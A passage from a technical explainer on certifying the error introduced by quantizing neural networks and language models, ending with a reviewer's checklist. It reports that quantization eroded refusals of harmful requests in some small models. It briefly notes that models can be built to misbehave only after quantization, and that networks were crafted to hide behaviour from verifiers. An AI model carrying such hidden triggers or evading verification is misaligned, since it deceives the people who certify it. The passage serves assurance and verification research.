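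softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k) · V,

where d_k is the length of each query and key.

In the feed-forward networks above, each product had a fixed weight as one of its factors. In attention, both factors depend on the input and both carry an error. If quantization changes q by a and k by b, their product changes by

(q + a)(k + b) − qk = qb + ka + ab.

If q = k = 10 and each is too large by 0.1, their product is off by 2.01. Bounding this error therefore requires limits on the sizes of the queries and keys, and those limits become looser in deeper layers.

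Softmax loosens the bounds if the analysis treats the weights separately. Suppose there are two tokens and both scores lie between −1 and 1. Each weight then lies between 0.119 and 0.881. If both values are 1, the output is always 1 because the weights sum to 1, but combining the separate ranges gives 0.238 to 1.762. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) finds exact bounds for such a weighted sum when each score can vary independently within its range. The tests used small attention classifiers, and the bounds are exact for this step, not for a whole transformer.

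Layer normalization subtracts the mean from a token's numbers and divides them by their standard deviation. Dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies errors, but the normalization also limits them, because none of the token's d normalized numbers can exceed √(d − 1) in size. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses this limit to stop bounds from growing indefinitely in small pretrained transformers. For the smallest GPT-2 model, d is 768 and the limit is 27.7, while a typical normalized number is around 1. The limit holds for any input and any weights before the normalization, so it gives almost no information about how close f̂ is to f.

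Formulas for the error of a whole transformer exist. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) bounds the error of a quantized attention head and transformer block, given limits on the queries, keys, values and normalized numbers. Someone would still have to prove useful limits on these quantities for a real model. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) combines the rounding errors of all the parts into one bound, but leaves the second-order error terms unspecified. Those terms are tiny at high precision but may not be at 4 bits.

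### Text has no natural box

Tokens are discrete, so they can't change slightly the way an image's brightness can. The model converts each token to a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a small box around one embedding usually contains no other token's embedding. An error bound over that box would cover many inputs that no text can produce, but it would not cover the same sentence with one word replaced.

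A region of real texts is finite but usually huge. The small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so there are about 10⁵² different ten-token prompts. A developer could test every text in a smaller region. For example, a 20-token prompt has about 3 million variants that differ in exactly one token, and running both models on all of them would give the worst-case error in the next token's scores. But the result would cover only that prompt and its variants, many of which are nonsense.

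Paraphrases make a more meaningful input region than a box. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* builds some of its regions from sets of five paraphrased sentences, and analysis over these regions distinguishes attention heads that look the same over a box.

### One changed token changes the rest

A language model computes scores for the next token, adds a token to the text, and uses the longer text as its next input. If the original model adds "not" and the quantized model adds "now", their inputs differ from then on. The error e(x) compares the two models on the same input, so it no longer describes the difference between their outputs.

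By the margin rule, the texts would still be identical if both models always picked the top token and it led by more than 2ε at every step. In practice, the top two tokens are nearly tied at some steps. If quantization changed each token choice independently with probability 3%, the chance of at least one change in a 100-token answer would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%.

Many token changes are harmless, such as replacing a word with a synonym. *Precision on Demand* (2026) looks at changed tokens in solutions to school maths problems, where a wrong number or operator directly changes the answer. As with image classifiers, changes are more common where the model is uncertain.

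Even the original model's choice of token is not always well defined, because the top two tokens can have exactly equal scores, and the choice then depends on how the software breaks ties. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found such ties at a median of 1.16% of steps when models ran in a common 16-bit format.

### The closest published guarantees

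The largest model with a proved bound on any part of its quantization error appears to be Llama-3.1-8B, in Calver's *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (2026). Calver quantizes only the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, which take about 17 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens. He stores keys in 8 bits and values in 4, and keeps the 16-bit originals in the computer's main memory.

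Each time an attention head runs, the system separately bounds the effect of quantizing the keys and the effect of quantizing the values. If the quantized keys move every score by at most Δ, each attention weight can change by at most a factor of e^(2Δ), because the numerator and denominator of softmax can each change by up to a factor of e^Δ. For the values, the system multiplies the largest error in each block of tokens by that block's total attention weight and adds the results. If one block has 90% of the attention and an error of 0.01, and another has 10% and an error of 0.05, the bound is 0.014. When its checks detect a problem, the system can recompute the attention from the 16-bit originals.

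These bounds apply to one head at one step, on the input the system has just received, not to a region. They also compare two versions of the head that receive the same query, although errors in earlier layers may already have changed it. Calver says the bounds give no guarantee for the whole model. In tests, the system matched the 16-bit version within noise on language modelling and retrieval, but lost some quality on tasks that depend heavily on the stored values.

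*Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) gives a different kind of guarantee for the final output of a much smaller transformer, which has 11,072 parameters and 4-bit weights. It bounds the model's average prediction loss over all 1,115,362 passages of 32 characters in a fixed Shakespeare text, with a stated statistical confidence. It does not bound the largest difference from the original model.

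### Guarantees for one layer

Many methods for quantizing language models process one layer at a time, using a sample of typical text called calibration data. OPTQ, also known as GPTQ, rounds a neuron's weights one by one and adjusts the weights not yet rounded to compensate for the error so far.

Suppose a neuron has two weights of 0.4, the quantization step is 1, and the only calibration input is (1, 1). The original output is 0.8. Rounding both weights to the nearest integer makes the output 0, an error of 0.8. OPTQ rounds the first weight to 0, raises the second to 0.8 to compensate, and rounds that to 1. The output is then 1, an error of 0.2.

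Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Post-Training Quantization*, proved the first such error bounds for OPTQ. Let each row of the matrix X be one calibration input to the layer, w the neuron's N original weights, q its quantized weights and s the step. Ignoring clamping,

‖Xw − Xq‖₂ ≤ (s/2) · √(‖X‖² + Nλ),

where ‖X‖² is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in X and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. In the example, with λ close to 0, the bound is 0.71.

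The bound doesn't cover other inputs. For the input (1, −1), the original neuron returns 0 but the OPTQ version returns −1, while plain rounding causes no error. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also give a formula for the average squared error on new inputs, which depends on how well the calibration data represent them. This formula doesn't limit the worst case, because it gives only an average for one neuron.

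The error can also be large at one position even when its Euclidean norm is small, and that may be enough to change a ranking. To bound the error at every position, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues analyse a version that rounds up or down at random, with each rounding error zero on average. For a neuron with 4,096 weights and 8,192 calibration inputs, this replaces a factor of 32 in the bound with about 10, and the new bound holds with a probability of at least 99.9%. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026) describes the same advantage for ordinary sums of n products, where random rounding errors grow with √n but worst-case errors grow with n.

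Liu and Zhu combine the layers' errors into an error for the whole network using a sum with one term per layer, like the sum used earlier to decide where to add bits. An error bound over a region would need a limit on each layer's own error that holds for every input in the region, and calibration data can't provide one. It would also need limits on how much the later layers amplify that error, and these limits multiply from layer to layer. In a network of 32 layers that can each amplify an error by a factor of 1.5, an error of 0.001 in the first layer's output could reach 288 at the network's output.

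Making each layer more accurate doesn't necessarily make the network more accurate. Newer methods, such as Qronos, correct each layer for errors inherited from earlier ones. Guo (2026), in *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*, gives an example where this correction increases the final error. Three weights in a chain, 1.4, 2 and 0.72, have a product of 2.016. Plain rounding gives 1 × 2 × 1 = 2, an error of 0.016. With compensation, the second layer's target becomes 2.8 to make up for the first layer's error, and this rounds to 3. The third layer's target becomes 0.672, which rounds to 1, so the product is 3 and the error is 0.984.

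Guo also tested such corrections on Pythia-160M, a small language model. They never increased a layer's error on the calibration text, but on other text they increased it for 11 or 12 of the 48 weight matrices, depending on which calibration text was used. The corrections can still be useful. On two 8-billion-parameter models quantized to 4 bits, a half-strength version improved the prediction of new text in all 12 comparisons.

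### What sampling can guarantee

Sampling works for a model of any size, because it only requires running both versions. Suppose a share p of inputs gives an error above ε. The chance that n independent random inputs all miss that share is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). If none of the n inputs gives an error above ε, then with confidence 1 − δ,

p ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(20) is about 3.0, so the error exceeds ε on at most 0.03% of inputs. If the error had exceeded ε on one of the 10,000 inputs, the limit would be about 0.047%. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about 3 million inputs, all with errors no greater than ε.

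Sampling can show that large errors are rare, whereas a robust error bound rules them out. At a rate of 0.03%, a service that answers a million questions a day could still make 300 large errors a day. The result also applies only to inputs from the same source as the sample, so it does not cover inputs chosen by someone searching for large errors. The sampled inputs must also be independent, so 10,000 tokens from 20 documents do not count as 10,000 samples.

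Some methods calculate the share of inputs whose error stays within a limit, instead of estimating it by sampling. The SimCert tool by Li and colleagues first bounds the error between two linear functions of the input, then uses the variance of those functions to bound the probability of a large error. In their illustration, this proves that at least 23.6% of inputs stay within the limit, compared with 13.9% for a method that ignores variance. Both figures are low, since the two linear functions guarantee that 77.8% of inputs stay within the limit. SimCert covers feed-forward networks but not transformers.

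A statistical guarantee can also apply to the quantized model alone. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) lets a model decline questions when it is uncertain, and sets the uncertainty threshold from sample questions. The measured risk stayed below the target of 0.10 at 16, 8 and 4 bits for all three models tested. The threshold came from the same version of the model that answered the questions, and one set on the original model might not have worked after quantization.

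### How far quantized language models move

Felicio tested 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Felicio gave each copy and its original the same text and recorded how often their top-ranked next tokens differed. This keeps the texts from diverging, but it doesn't measure how a changed token affects the rest of an answer.

The share of changed tokens was close to the average total variation between the models' probabilities. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 and the quantized model gives them 0.42, 0.40 and 0.18, the total variation is 0.10. Across the copies, the share of changed tokens was typically 1.05 times this average, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times in 95% of cases.

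Published comparisons more often report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(p/q) weighted by p, where p and q are the probabilities that the original and quantized models assign to each token. It is 0.022 in the three-token example. For models rounded to 4 bits, Felicio found a median KL divergence of 0.108, with values up to 0.75. The share of changed tokens is roughly the square root of the divergence times a multiplier, which ranges from 0.13 to 0.565 depending on the model and text. A divergence of 0.108 can therefore correspond to about 4% to 19% of tokens changed. At 2 bits, 94–100% of tokens changed.

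KL figures from different sources may not be comparable. For 50 popular models, *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports medians of 0.44 bits per byte of text at 8 bits and 0.49 at 4 bits. These cannot be compared with Felicio's figures, which are per token. Software errors can also distort the figures. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) found that a standard function understated the divergence of two nearly lossless 8-bit models by 19.0% and 4.4%. For one of them, it gave impossible negative values at 30.2% of tokens.

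### Refusals can change while quality looks stable

For safety, it matters which answers change. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested six models with up to about 7 billion parameters in several quantized formats. In nine of the 51 combinations of model and format, refusals of harmful requests fell by more than 10 percentage points although text quality stayed within 2 points of the baseline or improved. These are some of the nine:

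| Model | Quantization | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ, 4-bit | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ, 4-bit | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4-bit | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K, 2-bit | +2.39 | −12.27 |

The number of bits doesn't explain these results. The refusal rate, as judged by a language model, changed by at most 2.73 points with Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format for personal computers, but by up to 56.82 points with AWQ and 51.36 with GPTQ. The quality score measures similarity to a reference text, so a higher score doesn't show that a model is more capable. The study covers only small models and one set of quantized files, so its figures may not apply to larger models or other versions of the same formats.

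Other studies disagree on the direction of the effect. According to *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), quantization increases refusals in some models and reduces them in others. It also notes that earlier studies did not check whether random weight changes of the same size would do the same. Refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, so a few early changes could matter more than many later ones.

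All these measurements concern accidental damage, but someone can also deliberately make a model that behaves well before quantization and badly afterwards, so evaluating the original does not show whether the quantized version is safe.

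## Using a bound in a safety argument

When someone has already shown that the original network behaves acceptably, an error bound can extend that result to the quantized network. The bound alone doesn't show that either network is safe.

### Transferring a property

f satisfies a property over X with slack s if, for every input x in X, every output within s of f(x) is acceptable. If ε bounds the error over X and ε ≤ s, then the quantized output f̂(x) is within s of f(x), so it is acceptable.

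Each of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, for example, scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", meaning that no turn is needed, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. One published safety property, φ₃, requires that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when another aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards the network's own aircraft.

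Suppose a verifier proves that the "clear of conflict" score is always at least 0.05 above the lowest score. If quantization moves each of the five scores by at most ε = 0.02, the gap shrinks by at most 0.04 and the property still holds. If ε is 0.03, the gap could disappear and the argument fails. As in the margin rule, ε must be less than half the gap because both scores can move.

Many verifiers report only whether a property holds, not by how much. One can establish the slack by using the verifier to prove a stronger property, in this case that the gap is always larger than 2ε.

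The argument has six premises:

1. The property captures what safety requires.
2. Someone has proved it, with slack, for the same f that the error bound refers to.
3. The bound covers every output that the property mentions. QEBVerif's bound on a single score is not enough for φ₃.
4. ε and s use the same units and the same norm.
5. The bound's region contains the property's region, and the inputs in use fall inside both.
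6. The f̂ in the proof is the program that runs.

The fifth premise is often the hardest to meet because safety properties usually cover a whole class of situations, while most published error bounds cover only small boxes in the input space.

### From a small network to a large one

When Xiang and Shao checked small networks in place of 27 large ACAS Xu ones, they applied this argument to φ₃ in the opposite direction. This works because an error bound is the same in both directions. They call two networks with an error bound of ε "approximately bisimilar" with precision ε. (They define the error between the networks as the supremum of all such ε. This should be the infimum, since every larger number also qualifies.)

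The safety check for each of the 27 networks enlarged the set of unsafe outputs by the error bound ε and tested whether the small network could reach the enlarged set. If it couldn't, the original network was safe.

| Result for the original network | Networks | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Proved safe through the small network | 18 | 0.0013 to 0.0254 |
| Undecided, but actually safe | 6 | 0.0369 to 0.1838 |
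| Undecided, and actually unsafe | 3 | 0.0018 to 0.0067 |

Among the safe networks, the argument worked for every ε up to 0.0254 and failed for every larger ε. No bound could have made the argument work for the three unsafe networks.

The method seems to save only a modest amount of total verification time, judging by Xiang and Shao's figures, though they call the reduction significant. Verifying all 27 original networks took 2,238 seconds, of which the nine undecided ones took 1,792. Checking the small networks first and then those nine originals would take about 1,805 seconds, 19% less, not counting the time to compute ε.

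### Verifying the quantized network directly

The alternative is to prove the property for f̂ directly. This needs no slack, error bound or evidence about f, and it can succeed where the transfer fails. In the two-input example, suppose the output must be at least 0.1 at all nine inputs near (9, 6). The original network's lowest output is 0.164, so the slack is 0.064. The worst-case error is 0.067, so the transfer fails even with the tightest possible bound. But the quantized network's lowest output is 0.125, so it satisfies the requirement. The transfer fails because it combines the original network's lowest output, at (8, 7), with the largest error, which occurs at a different input, (9, 6).

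Direct verification is usually better than using an error bound when there is only one property to check and a verifier can handle the quantized network. An exact error bound is often harder to compute because the solver has to model both networks. Direct verification is also better if the developer retrained the network after quantizing it, since the old evidence about f may then have little relevance to f̂.

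The error bound is more useful when many properties share a region, because the same ε applies to all of them. It is also useful when f̂ must stay close to f, for example because f is the approved reference design, or when f̂ is too hard to verify directly but a layer-by-layer error bound is tight enough.

If the evidence about the original network f consists of tests, it is often simpler to repeat them with the quantized network f̂. A bound adds information only for inputs that nobody recorded. Recorded inputs are also not enough when the network's output affects its later inputs, because f̂ may then receive inputs that f did not.

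### Errors in a control loop

A controller receives the state of a system, such as a car's position in its lane, and its output helps determine the next state. The controller's quantization error disturbs the system at every step, and these disturbances can build up.

Let g(x, u) be the next state when the current state is x and the controller's output is u. Run one copy of the system with f and another with f̂, starting from the same state, and let d_t be the distance between their states after t steps. Then

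d_{t+1} ≤ L·d_t + B·ε.

L is the largest factor by which one step of the original loop can multiply the distance between two states. B is the most the next state can change per unit change in controller output. The first term carries the existing deviation forward, and the second adds the effect of the new quantization error.

If ε is 0.1 and B is 0.1, each step adds up to 0.01. After n steps, the deviation is at most

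0.01 × (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.0995 | 0.09999… |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.05 | 0.126 | 2.09 | 26.1 |

With L = 0.9, the deviation never reaches 0.1. With L = 1.05, the bound keeps growing but stays below 0.1 for the first eight steps, which may be enough for a short manoeuvre. The real deviation can be much smaller, because the formula assumes that every error increases the deviation as much as possible.

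Suppose the next state is 1.1x + 0.1u. Without control, x grows by 10% per step. The controller u = −2x makes the next state 0.9x, so x shrinks towards zero. Rounding u to the nearest multiple of 0.2 introduces an error of at most 0.1. When x is positive but below 0.05, u rounds to zero and x grows again. Once x passes 0.05, u rounds to −0.2, which subtracts 0.02 from the next state. From a positive starting state, x therefore ends up moving between about 0.035 and 0.055 instead of settling at zero, which is within the limit of 0.1.

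The error bound has to hold at the states that the quantized system visits, which may differ from those of the original. With L = 0.9, it is enough that the original's states stay inside X and at least 0.1 from its boundary. If the deviation is at most 0.1 at one step, the quantized system's state is also in X, so the bound applies there and the deviation at the next step is also at most 0.1. Control engineers study a related question, whether nearby trajectories stay close, which they call incremental stability. Li and colleagues connect it to their similarity problem.

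The formula doesn't work for ACAS Xu, because a tiny change in the scores can turn "strong left" into "strong right", so no finite L exists. One remedy is to prove that the advice stays the same throughout the encounter. Another is to analyse the encounter allowing any advice whose score is within 2ε of the original network's lowest. Xiang and Shao's results concern single decisions, so they don't show that a whole encounter ends safely.

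### The program that runs

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but floating-point hardware rounds after every operation, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 is rounded away, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can be sound for exact arithmetic and still be wrong about the deployed program. They built networks whose behaviour changed with the precision or order of the calculations, and every verifier they tested missed the change in at least some of them. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic therefore doesn't protect against a supplier who deliberately hides such behaviour. Because these networks were designed to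 mislead verifiers, the results don't measure how often ordinary networks fail after deployment.

Szász and colleagues say that layer-by-layer bounds can be sound in practice if the order of operations is fixed and the analysis follows the same order, precision and rounding rules. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising alternative. This favours full quantization over weight-only quantization, which leaves the device computing in floating point. Integer additions give the same result in any order unless they overflow, so an integer-only device can reproduce the f̂ in the proof bit for bit.

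The original network's rounding matters less. In the transfer argument, f doesn't run on the device, so it can remain an exact mathematical function as long as it is defined that way in both proofs. But tests run a floating-point version of f, so if the evidence about f comes from tests, the difference between that version and the exact f has to be added to ε.

**Limited accumulators.** A chip sums each neuron's products of weights and inputs in a register called an accumulator. The product of an 8-bit weight and an unsigned 8-bit input can reach 32,640 in magnitude. A signed 16-bit accumulator overflows at the second such product, while a 32-bit one can hold about 65,000. Zhang and colleagues round and clamp each hidden value but set no limit on the sum before that step. Li and colleagues leave out saturation entirely and suggest avoiding it by using temporary registers with enough bits.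 Anyone using either bound has to show that the device's accumulators are wide enough.

The software that installs a network can also change it. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) gives the example of deployment software that quantizes some matrix multiplications on the fly to suit an accelerator chip. A bound proved for the exported file then applies to a different network from the one that runs on the chip.

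Verifying the program's code would be more direct, but current tools are not ready for this. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code written in C. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of them and an incorrect one on 3%. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. One example uses the activation function x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic it can decrease, returning 0.9375 for 15 but about 0.9374999 for a slightly larger number.

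### Adding an allowance for floating point

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, closes this gap for robustness proofs that use a Lipschitz constant K, a limit on how fast the margin between two classes can change as the input moves. If the margin at x is larger than K·r, the predicted class stays the same for every input within distance r. Murray found inputs for which a formally verified certifier guaranteed that the class would not change, but it did change under 32-bit execution. The distances were extremely small at 32 bits and larger at 16 bits.

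The corrected condition is

margin at x > K·r + E₁ + E₂,

where E₁ allows for rounding when the network runs on x and E₂ for rounding when it runs on any other input within distance r. To compute these allowances, Murray bounds the rounding error layer by layer. At every layer, the method also checks that no number can overflow.

These are the shares of test images that the two conditions certify for 32-bit networks:

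| Images | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% |

The allowances assume the worst case, so the large drop for CIFAR-10 doesn't mean that rounding would change those answers. Murray reduced the loss by also running the network at 64 bits and measuring the actual rounding error at x. The share of CIFAR-10 images that the network classified correctly and the method certified still fell from 35.95% to 25.57%. Measuring the error at x can't replace E₂, because E₂ has to cover every input within distance r.

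The same kind of allowance can extend a quantization bound. If the exact f̂ is within ε of f, and the running program is within D of the exact f̂, then the program is within ε + D of f. But at 16 bits, Murray's method certified none of the standard test images, although it could still rule out overflow. One reason is that the allowance grows quickly once the number of inputs to a layer, multiplied by the largest relative rounding error, approaches 1. At 16 bits, that product is 1.5 for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. A network with 4-bit weights and 16-bit arithmetic may therefore have no useful bound on its arithmetic error, even if it has a good bound on the error from quantizing its weights.

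### What the bound leaves out

The bound doesn't cover the original network's mistakes or inputs outside the region X. The device therefore needs to detect inputs outside X and respond to them safely.

The proof also doesn't cover hardware faults, because it assumes that memory and circuits work correctly. In the two-input example, the device stores the weight 1.25 as the integer 5, or 0101 in binary. If a fault flips the first bit, the device reads 1101, which stands for −3, and the weight becomes −0.75. At (9, 6), the output falls to 0 and the error grows in magnitude from −0.067 to −0.192. A tighter bound wouldn't address this, but error-correcting memory or regular checks of the stored weights would.

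### What regulators and standards ask

Aviation regulators are still writing their rules for machine learning. The *Concept Paper* from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, offers guidance for systems that assist people (Level 1) or work together with them (Level 2). EASA has also taken a first step towards regulation with NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation (Aviacionaldia, *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, 2025). In September 2026, EASA was still moving towards such requirements (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026).

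SAE International, an American body, and EUROCAE, a European one, are jointly writing the industry standard most relevant to quantization, called both SAE ARP6983 and EUROCAE ED-324. Its publication date has slipped repeatedly. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) gave the second quarter of 2025 as the expected date of the first public version. By August 2025, the target was June 2026, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the two bodies' slides about the seventh draft. EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

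The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. It will exclude the most critical functions, those above assurance level C (A is the strictest). Under the draft process, developers turn the trained model into a precise description, implement it on the target hardware, and check that the implementation preserves the model's behaviour. The slides describe the approach as "performance-based" and don't mention a worst-case error bound, though the final text may differ.

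Under such a process, if quantization comes before the precise description, the description can list the integers and rounding rules, and the implementation can match it exactly. If quantization comes afterwards, the implementation can't match the description exactly, and an error bound is one way to show how much the behaviour changed.

For road vehicles, the corresponding document is ISO/PAS 8800, an AI safety specification published in December 2024. As of December 2026, neither it nor the aviation documents are binding law, so they do not legally require a developer to prove a worst-case bound.

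### A reviewer's checklist

1. **Files.** Check that the weights in the proof are the ones on the device, especially after a rebuild.
2. **Property and slack.** Ask who proved the property for f, over which region and with how much slack. A slack estimated from tests is not a proved one.
3. **Outputs and units.** If the property compares two scores, the bound must cover both scores or their difference. Check that ε and s use the same norm and scale.
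4. **Region.** Check that the bound's region contains the property's region, and ask what share of recorded inputs falls inside it. If readings vary continuously, a bound over grid points needs an extra allowance.
5. **Input scaling.** Find out what each network receives for the same sensor reading, including any rounding or clipping.
6. **Arithmetic.** Compare the rounding rule, treatment of ties, clamping and accumulator width in the proof with those on the chip.
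7. **Remaining floating point.** If any part of f̂ runs in floating point, look for a separate allowance for its rounding and for a fixed order of operations.
8. **Solver.** Ask whether the solver's own rounding could affect the result, and count timeouts as unproved.
9. **Search for large errors.** Run both networks on many inputs and compare the largest error found with ε.
10. **Match with the device.** For an integer network, compare the device's outputs with those of the model in the proof. They should agree bit for bit.
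11. **Feedback.** If the output affects later inputs, ask for L, the number of steps and a proof that the quantized system stays inside the region.
12. **Everything else.** Identify the separate evidence for the original's mistakes, inputs outside the region and hardware faults.
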